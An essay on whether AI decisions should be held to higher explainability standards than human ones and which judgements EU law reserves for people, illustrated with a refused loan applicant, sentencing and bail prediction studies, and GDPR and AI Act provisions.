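A loan officer who refused Anna without using a model might sincerely believe, and tell her, that her debts were too high, when the real cause was her appearance. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke".

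Cases like this have led some philosophers to object that demands for explainable AI hold machines to a standard that people cannot meet. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque too.
2. People often make up the reasons they give, after they have decided.
3. We accept their decisions anyway.
4. So we should not ask more of machines.

Brains are opaque. Neuroscientists know roughly how neurons excite and inhibit one another, but they cannot tell from a judge's brain why one factor outweighed another in a sentencing decision. That alone need not trouble Anna, since an officer could know their own reasons without knowing anything about neurons. The argument is persuasive only if people are also wrong about their reasons.

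### Do people know their own reasons?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but about 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and about 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

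In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in about 13 per cent of these trials, or about a quarter counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness. Some praised details, such as earrings, that were missing from the photograph they had actually chosen.

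Little depended on the choices in these experiments, and people choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report. A loan officer, by contrast, works from a file and applies lending criteria. The experiments prove that a sincere and fluent reason can be false, but not that a loan officer's reasons usually are. Still, expertise may not protect people much from bias. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors similarly, although the great majority of both tried to be impartial.

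People may also overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is why people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether the double standard is justified.

### A tumour detector and a loan

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the fact that people often cannot explain their own decisions. We can compare these conclusions using Anna's loan and a hospital program that marks possible tumours on breast scans. Every patient the program flags goes for further tests.

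Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but oppose the demand to see a system's inner workings. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. A record of her brain states would be useless to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. An equivalent explanation for a machine would state how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. Anna could learn that the default counted most against her, and a radiologist could see which part of a scan led the program to flag it. How strictly a decision-maker is checked should depend on what is at stake, whether it is a person or a program. Zerilli and colleagues accept that regulators could reasonably ask more of AI if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

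In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue against always putting explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, while a mistaken theory about breast cancer led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary until trials refuted it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises London's view as being that putting explanation first is unjustified where people understand the underlying causes poorly, because patients suffer when diseases go undiagnosed.

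This suits the tumour detector. The hospital can measure the program's accuracy because further tests show whether a flagged patient has cancer, and many of the tumours it misses come to light later. The bank knows less about its model, because it never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Even an accurate model would not protect Anna from the stranger's default.

In medicine, too, the benefit of an accurate program depends on whether doctors use it and how well. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. To apply London's argument properly, a hospital would have to test the program together with the doctors who will use it. *The virtues of interpretable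 Medical AI*, a direct reply to arguments like London's, points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes.

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Refusing a loan can do serious harm, so it needs an explanation. Software that detects cancerous moles does not, in his view, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, and dermatologists also find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like.

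That exemption is harder to defend when a program replaces a person. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Buijsman discusses, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The second radiologist might have caught a tumour that the program missed. But the new arrangement detected cancer better overall, which is a stronger argument for it than the claim that a biopsy does little harm.

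Robbins concludes that banks should not use machine learning for loan decisions at all, because an explanation helps only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that one can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores and still need data to find the best combination. Anna's bank could likewise settle on income, debts and payment history, and let a training program find the curves of an additive model.

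Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is a means to ends that people can reach without it. Buijsman describes the three ends she discusses. Decision-makers need a justification for relying on an output, which evidence of reliability can supply. Organisations need to prevent discrimination, which they can detect by comparing outcomes across groups. People also need to reconcile a machine's judgement with their own, and she thinks knowing which features the system considered is enough for that. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are hard to extract.

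A hospital could use Krishnan's strategy to pursue all the ends she lists. Robbins mentions that the mole detector performed poorly on dark skin, a fault that a test on many patients would reveal but an explanation of one image would not. Statistics would also serve Anna better than an explanation if the use of her postcode disadvantaged people of her ethnic origin. But Anna also wants to contest a refusal that resulted from somebody else's debt, and no statistic would reveal that debt to her. Krishnan's strategy is reasonable, but her list of ends is incomplete for lending.

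### Testing a drug and judging a person

Babic and colleagues observe that people trust paracetamol although researchers do not fully understand how it works. People trust it because it has a record of relieving pain and because they trust the institutions that test and approve medicines. One might hope to trust a scoring model for similar reasons.

A drug trial measures whether patients get better, which is also what each patient wants. Anna's bank wants profitable loans, and it can make them while wrongly refusing her. Unlike a drug, the refusal also rests on a claim about the person it affects. The bank judged Anna too likely to default, and she may know something that proves this wrong.

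Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses think explanations matter even if the outcomes are equally good without them. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, and Vaassen argues that people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that power over others is legitimate only if those who hold it can explain how they use it.

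The need for an explanation depends on the particular decision, not on whether it is made in medicine or banking. A patient ranked near the bottom of a hospital's list for a scarce kidney may fairly ask why. But when a bank's software blocks a card because a payment looks fraudulent, the customer only has to confirm the payment, and Robbins sees no need for an explanation.

### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

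People often accept unexplained decisions from one another, as the objection also assumes, but not from those with the most power over them. Courts normally give reasons for their judgments, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to do the same for its decisions. These duties concern whether a decision is right, regardless of what the official was thinking.

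Babic and colleagues separate motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease, expecting the donation service to test him. This explains what he did but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. Similarly, an American appeal court asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the judge, as a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police.

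Made-up reasons do less damage in such a system because other people can examine the stated reasons on their merits. Zerilli and colleagues counter that appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of a witness's credibility, and that many discretionary decisions by judges escape close review. A judge can also decide what seems fair and then search the precedents for support.

For AI, Babic and colleagues want a right to a justification instead of a right to an explanation. They think LIME and SHAP cannot provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide, and that people rather than programs should write the justifications. The hospital would justify its tumour detector by weighing the cancers it finds against the needless biopsies it causes, and the bank would justify its lending criteria and its cut-off.

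That would not be enough for Anna. Suppose the model refused her a loan because of her postcode, and the bank justified the refusal by citing her card debts. High debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, but if the bank had approved 90 of 100 otherwise similar applicants with the same debts from other districts, her debts were probably not why it refused her. She would need to know the cause to show that the bank had treated her differently. Under the GDPR, the bank has to explain the principles it "actually applied", not others that would have supported the same result.

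Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that the person who decides can explain the decision without referring to the AI. In one example, a health insurer lets software pay every claim that scores above a threshold. Employees assess the other claims without AI assistance, so whoever rejects a claim can explain the rejection. Anna's bank could let its model approve loans and have officers decide the rest without seeing the score. The reasons an officer gave would then be the reasons for the refusal, provided that officers know their own reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson doubted.

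### Reasons to ask more of machines

If Anna suspects that her postcode counted against her, the bank can change it and run the model again, but it cannot repeat an officer's decision in the same way. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use this kind of difference to defend a double standard that requires more transparency from algorithms than from people. They and their opponents agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, while nobody can do the same with a brain. People are therefore more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people decide.

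Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. From Dennett's intentional stance, the stabilising system falsely "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push its nose down. This account leaves out the fault that mattered, the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. That right prevents a bank from monitoring everything an officer thinks, though it may log everything its model does.

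This argument supports giving design information to engineers and inspectors. An inspector of the tumour detector might ask which scanners produced the training images, because the program could fail on images from a different machine. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, regards opacity in medical models as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that they generalise. But design information would not help Anna much with her refusal.

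Another reason for caution is that a widely used model can repeat the same mistake across many decisions. Suppose Anna applies to three banks, and the officers at each would wrongly refuse one in five applicants like her. If their mistakes are independent, all three banks will wrongly refuse 8 in 1,000 such applicants. If the banks share a model that makes the same mistakes at each, that figure rises to 200 in 1,000. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions, so any stricter standard should depend on the stakes, not on the use of a machine. That is right in principle, but shared models raise the stakes of decisions that used to affect one customer at one bank. Like the postcode problem, repeated errors call more for testing the model than for explaining individual decisions.

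Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that demanding more of it is a double standard. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people know roughly which prejudices to expect from a loan officer. AI systems vary widely and change fast, and they may discriminate in new ways while giving plausible reasons. Hill would make the same demands of a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable. His argument fits a language model that screens job applicants better than it fits Anna's scoring model, which an analyst can test for the familiar problem of postcodes.

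### Which version of the objection affects EU law?

Zerilli and colleagues worried in 2018 that the GDPR's wording on explanations might extend to a system's inner workings. That year, a committee of the British House of Lords wanted to delay systems that could not give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The CJEU eased the worry about the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the counterfactual explanations it suggested are among the forms that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Article 13 of the AI Act likewise requires usable information, not full insight into a model. Their objection therefore applies to little in EU law.

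London's version bears on whether the unfinished transparency standard should require every high-risk system to show reasons for each output, which standards bodies have yet to decide. Because the standard is not specific to any sector, such a rule would cover tumour detectors as well as credit scores. Manufacturers might then give up some accuracy, or add explanations that doctors could not rely on. The drafters could avoid this by making the requirement depend on what the system is used for.

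Article 86 already comes close to what Robbins recommends. It covers decisions but leaves out medical devices, so Anna could use it once it applies, but the patient with the flagged scan could not. Krishnan's version raises a harder question for human oversight under Article 14, because experiments give only weak support to the idea that explanations help people catch a system's errors. Other safeguards might protect people better.

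EU law does contain a double standard in the conditions that trigger these rights. If an officer had read a paper file and refused Anna on a hunch, she would have suffered the same harm but could not use the rights to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive, the GDPR or the AI Act. If the need for an explanation depends on that harm, as Robbins argues, the law should treat human and automated refusals alike. Legislators could do this without weakening the rules for AI by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for every refusal.

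## What in human judgement must AI not replace, according to EU policy, and are the reasons sound?

Requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal would not settle who should make the decision. EU policy documents reserve some decisions for people, especially court decisions. Under *Recital 61* of the AI Act, judges may use AI tools for support, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

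### What the documents reserve for people

The European Parliament took a similar position twice in 2021. A January resolution stated that AI "cannot replace the human being" in giving judgments or making final decisions in court, according to its summary, *Artificial intelligence*. The committee draft had also included a right for anyone subject to an AI-based decision to see a public official, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence*.

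In October, the European Parliament went further in *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). It called for a ban on using AI to propose judicial decisions, opposed using AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime, and wanted an accountable human to take every decision with legal effect in policing and justice. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

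The Ethics Guidelines of 2019 apply well beyond the courts. They call for AI systems to help people make their own informed choices, and they treat the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision as central to people's autonomy. They also state that people should remain free not to use AI in a particular situation.

That right is now in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces it through a 1995 directive to a French law of 1978. The Commission gave two reasons for the 1995 version. It wanted people to take part in decisions that matter to them, instead of having a powerful institution decide from their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abdicate their responsibility. Bygrave adds that being judged by a machine may sometimes insult a person's dignity, whatever the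 result.

The AI Act does not go as far as Parliament wanted, because none of its articles forbids software that drafts judgments. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies such software as high-risk, even for small claims, so a company can sell it if it meets the Act's requirements. A judge might then sign 60 drafts a day, and recital 61 does not specify how much the judge must do for a decision to count as human-driven.

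The European Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address, as long as it suggests no answers. Experiments give some support to having the judge draft first, since people in them relied less on a machine's advice after forming their own view.

### Two meanings of "cannot replace"

When Parliament says that AI "cannot replace" a judge, it may mean that no machine is able to do the job, or that no machine is allowed to. The documents contain both claims.

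| Passage | Reason | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's October 2021 resolution, recital B | No program matches human flexibility over wider domains, or in tasks that require understanding of context or critical analysis | AI cannot |
| The same resolution, paragraph 24 | Predictive policing cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do | AI cannot |
| The same resolution, paragraph 16 | Someone accountable must take the decision | AI should not |
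| Commission's reasons for the forerunner of Article 22 | People should take part, and officials should not abdicate responsibility | AI should not |
| AI Act, recital 42, on the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Authorities should judge people on what they actually did | AI should not |
| AI Act, recital 61 | Biases, errors and opacity, but also a flat statement that the final decision stays human | Both |

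Recital 61's reasons could become outdated as AI improves, because the only risks it names are faults that engineers can reduce. If a system became less biased, less error-prone and easier to understand than the average judge, those reasons would favour the system. A reason based on who should decide, rather than on ability, can still hold however much the technology improves.

### Why some thinkers say machines lack judgement

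The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist of following rules, because somebody has to see that a rule applies. If a program needs a second rule to pick out the relevant facts, it needs a third to apply the second, and so on. People avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people, so some features of a situation matter to them from the start. For example, a loan officer can see without consulting a list that a death in the family might explain a missed payment.

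Dreyfus criticised programs written by hand, and the later success of learned models supports that criticism. In the 1992 edition he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and their kind of body. Language models are strong evidence against this, because they have learned a great deal about what matters to people from text, without a human body or human needs.

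Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made both claims in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that a machine would always remain alien to some human concerns because it had not lived a human life. He also held that a computer should not do the work of a judge or a psychiatrist even if it could. His best-known conclusion, that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", mixes the two claims. He based it on the fact that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so it would no longer apply if somebody learned how.

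In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation and pattern recognition that machines do extremely well, from judgement. He defines judgement as deliberation by someone who is committed to the world as it is and takes responsibility for whether their ideas fit it. Smith argued that existing approaches, including deep learning, were not leading to machines with judgement, though he did not rule out that a machine could ever have it.

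The model that scored Anna has the defect Smith describes. It takes a default of 1,900 euros as an input and cannot check whether she ever bought anything from the furniture retailer. But the loan officer did not check either. If judgement requires caring whether a record is true, many busy officials do not exercise it. An AI agent that wrote to the retailer to check would have served Anna better than the officer did.

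### The record of statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for more than seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which both predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or reoffending. The formulas did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate.

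The best-known comparison with judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used records of 758,027 defendants in New York City to train a model, an ensemble of decision trees like Anna's, to predict who would fail to appear in court if released before trial. In their simulation, releasing people by predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear.

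Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit. If so, the model would wrongly rate a dangerous defendant as safe.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed, which leaves 80. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare those 80 with the strict judge's 80. The model's choices led to fewer failures. But the method tests only decisions to jail more people. To estimate what would happen if the model released people whom judges had jailed, the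 researchers had to assume that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records.

People also disagree with one another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only 3 of them. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

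Where a correct answer exists, noise adds to error just as bias does:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

If a bank's officers estimate risk correctly on average, but their individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their mean squared error is 100, the same as for a model that is always 10 points too high. A conventional scoring model does not vary in this way, but it repeats its mistakes, whereas an applicant such as Anna might do better with another officer.

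All this evidence concerns prediction. A formula may predict reoffending better than a judge does, but that does not show what sentence an offender deserves.

### How far AI has moved since the texts were written

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran extended the comparison from prediction to legal decisions by giving OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, and some had precedent on the defendant's side. The model's decisions followed precedent regardless of how the defendant was portrayed, while the sympathetic portrayal had influenced the judges much more than precedent had. Asking the model to behave more like a human judge did not change this.

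In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a dispute over a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, whereas federal judges had done so about half the time. Whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge depends on what judges are for. A judge who is moved by sympathy may be noticing something the law leaves out, or may be treating similar cases differently.

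Other professions show a similar change. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested a system on 304 difficult medical cases in which it had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, though the researchers did not let the doctors consult colleagues or reference works. In OpenAI's GDPval test, also from 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations compared work by AI and by people without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the human work in just under half the tasks at launch, and in about 71 per cent by the end of that year.

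AI seems to share some weaknesses of human judgement. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found in 2025 that leading models, when asked the same hard legal question twice, could favour one party and then the other. Kahneman and his co-authors would call this kind of inconsistency "noise".

Recital B of the European Parliament's October 2021 resolution states that no program matches human flexibility over wider domains or in tasks requiring context and critical analysis. This is no longer true. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can read a case file, criticise the arguments in it, draft a judgment, and do expert work in medicine, software and mathematics. Such models still make mistakes, sometimes of kinds people would not expect, so a court would have to test one before relying on it. But a general claim that machines cannot judge is now a poor basis for a law.

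Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more carefully that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready for and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the decision itself. Anna's bank, for example, now checks whether her file contains a default instead of judging whether she is reliable. This is a good objection to the bank's scoring model, but a weaker one to a language model that could read a letter from her.

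### Reasons that do not depend on ability

Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, ask why the GDPR should limit automated decisions if these prove quicker and more accurate than human ones. Only reasons why AI should not make such decisions, even if it can make them well, can answer that question.

One such reason is individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. A more accurate model would not solve the problem, because Anna's 22 per cent would still be based on how people with similar files behaved.

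People generalise too. A loan officer who thinks a nurse is a safe borrower is relying on what they know about other nurses. The remaining difference is that the officer can consider something nobody listed beforehand, while the scoring model can use only its fixed inputs. This is a clearer reason to value openness to new considerations than to value human judgement in particular, since a language model may also have that openness.

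Responsibility is a stronger reason. The European Parliament wants a natural or legal person to answer for every decision taken with the help of AI. Nobody can dismiss or fine a scoring model. But people can answer for a decision without making it personally. Anna's bank, as a legal person, is responsible for its refusals whether an officer or a program issues them. Adding an officer to the process can even weaken responsibility because, as Green warned, the organisation may then blame the officer for a system the officer did not choose.

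For courts, responsibility is tied to democratic legitimacy. Citizens accept a judge's power partly because the law sets out how judges take office, what they must explain and who can reverse their decisions. A parliament could in principle pass a law giving some of that power to a program, much as it lets speed cameras trigger fines. That law would be democratic in origin, but defendants would still face a decision-maker that bears none of the consequences of the law it applies.

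Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson developed this last point in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A human judge could one day be put on trial, and knows what losing five years in prison would mean. This is the most plausible version of the idea that people have a right to be judged by a peer. No gain in accuracy would give a machine the same standing, and the judge need not be wise or come from the defendant's neighbourhood. The argument is weaker in Anna's case, since few people think a loan officer's authority depends on also being a borrower.

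### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects four general arguments for such a right: that people are more accurate, that individuals have an interest in taking part and giving reasons, that the state owes them individual and reasoned treatment, and that machine decisions harm society as a whole. He writes about American public bodies, but most of his reasoning also applies to Article 22.

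He first observes that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the model, collect the data and maintain the system. The right must therefore mean human involvement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone, and its defenders have to show why that moment matters. Accuracy cannot justify the right if machines make fewer errors. He thinks participation also fails to justify it, because most criminal defendants in America take part through a lawyer, and the few who represent themselves must follow rules they barely understand.

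Huq also argues that dignity can be a reason to prefer a machine. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank people within minutes, air their failings in public and take a dislike to them. Some would prefer a machine that has no opinion of them. Anna, who is embarrassed about her card debts, might be one of these people.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. It would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. A credit model is calibrated if about 22 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 22 per cent default. He would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or for ethical or other morally charged judgements. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* stresses that Huq wants better machines, not an immediate replacement of officials.

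Appeals to human reviewers can make decisions worse, as Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades, flawed reviewers may wrongly raise many of them. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 60 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 60 appeal, along with 70 people whom the model refused correctly. If reviewers fix 20 of the 30 mistakes but reverse 25 of the 70 correct refusals, total errors rise from 60 to 65. If the bank instead reviewed only appeals that presented new facts, and reviewers fixed the same 20 mistakes but reversed only 5 correct refusals, total errors would fall to 45.

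But calibration does not protect individuals from false data. Huq himself retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error went uncorrected until one conscientious person looked into it. The due process element of the proposal might cover her case, but she would need a way to say that the record was not hers, and someone or something with the power to act on her objection.

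Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to one argument for participation, though he does not find it compelling. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if they can take part as responsible equals when it is applied to them. Because Huq excludes morally charged judgements, his position on courts differs less from recital 61 than the title of his article suggests. His main objection is to rules like Article 22, which also cover lenders and employers.

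### Scoring a loan

Deciding on Anna's loan is mostly a matter of prediction, so the claim that AI cannot replace human judgement is weakest here. As far as loan records can show, models predict default at least as well as loan officers do. The reasons why AI should not replace human judgement are also fairly weak in this case, because the bank is responsible whether a model or an officer decides, and lending money does not express a community's moral verdict.

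Anna needs a hearing where she can tell somebody with the power to correct the file that she never shopped at the furniture retailer. The Commission's original concern with participation supports this. A hearing doesn't require an officer to reassess the score, and an AI agent could investigate her complaint as long as the bank was accountable for the result and a person remained available if the agent failed.

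### Sentencing an offender

Sentencing combines a prediction with a moral judgement. Suppose two men, aged 19 and 45, commit the same burglary and neither has a criminal record. A risk tool will usually rate the younger man as more likely to reoffend, because young people reoffend more often. Many courts, however, treat youth as a reason for leniency, and they cannot use data to settle which use of his age is right.

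*Beyond Algorithmic Equality* argues that punishment should respond to people's choices, meaning how they behave when they have the knowledge and resources to choose differently, and that this principle is a reason to limit the variables that can influence punishment. Neither man chose his age, so a judge who gave the younger man a longer sentence for the same statistical reason would also violate the principle, while a program without access to his age might respect it. The principle therefore limits what anyone may consider, but it does not show that a person must make the decision.

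The case for a human judge rests on the philosopher Antony Duff's view that punishment communicates the community's censure to the offender. Someone has to mean that censure on the community's behalf, and a program that produces the words does not mean them. According to the argument from role reversal, this should also be someone whom the same law could punish. Noise in sentencing remains a serious problem, but courts could reduce it by showing judges the range of sentences in similar cases after the judges have formed a first view.

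Courts also sometimes recognise a wrong that the law has overlooked. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) raises the concern that AI adjudication would interfere with this. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and the judges who ended that rule had to depart from long-standing doctrine. A model that always follows the established rule, as GPT-5 did in the car accident case, would presumably have upheld the husband's immunity. Parliaments can also correct such rules, but the victim in the 1991 case would have had to wait for Parliament to act.

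### Deciding whether a case is an exception

In Meehl's classic example of an exception, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Meehl also warned that experts think they have found such exceptions far too often, and later evidence supports him.

Suppose another applicant, Marek, missed five months of loan payments while he was in a coma after a road accident, and has paid on time since. The scoring model has no input for comas, so it treats his missed payments like anyone else's. It cannot take the coma into account, and more data of the same kind would not change that. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether a rule does justice to people like him: how far it is individualised, how uncertain it is and how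 much harm it may do. A refusal would harm Marek, and his score leaves out the fact that matters most. The model's measured uncertainty might still be low, since its training data may include thousands of borrowers with five missed payments. Marek therefore has to be able to bring up the coma himself.

A language model could identify why his hospital letter matters, so even here the "cannot" claim is true of only one kind of system. The case would be harder if his injuries had permanently reduced his income and the risk really were high, because lending to him would then be generosity with the bank's money. A program could apply a policy on such cases more consistently than officers, but the bank's management should decide how generous the policy is and take responsibility for it.

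### Which conclusions survive

If AI can judge as well as people, the policies fare differently:

| Policy | What remains of the case for it |
|---|---|
| A natural or legal person answers for every decision | All of it |
| No predictions of crime from profiling alone | Most of it, because it concerns what people did and not how accurate the prediction is |
| A judge decides guilt and sentence | The arguments from censure, legitimacy and role reversal |
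| A judge decides undisputed payment orders | Little, if the debtor can object and then reach a judge |
| No AI proposals for judgments | Only the evidence that people rely too much on a machine's draft |
| No solely automated loan refusals | Little for a general prohibition, but a strong case for a right to be heard and to have errors corrected |

Keeping a human decision for reasons of legitimacy can harm the people being judged. If the New York simulation is even roughly right, judges who decide on release without a risk estimate keep many people in jail who would have come back to court. A legislature may still want a judge to decide whether someone is detained before trial, despite this harm. The European Parliament's 2021 resolution does not estimate the harm, and its members had less reason to look for an estimate while they believed that machines could not do the work.
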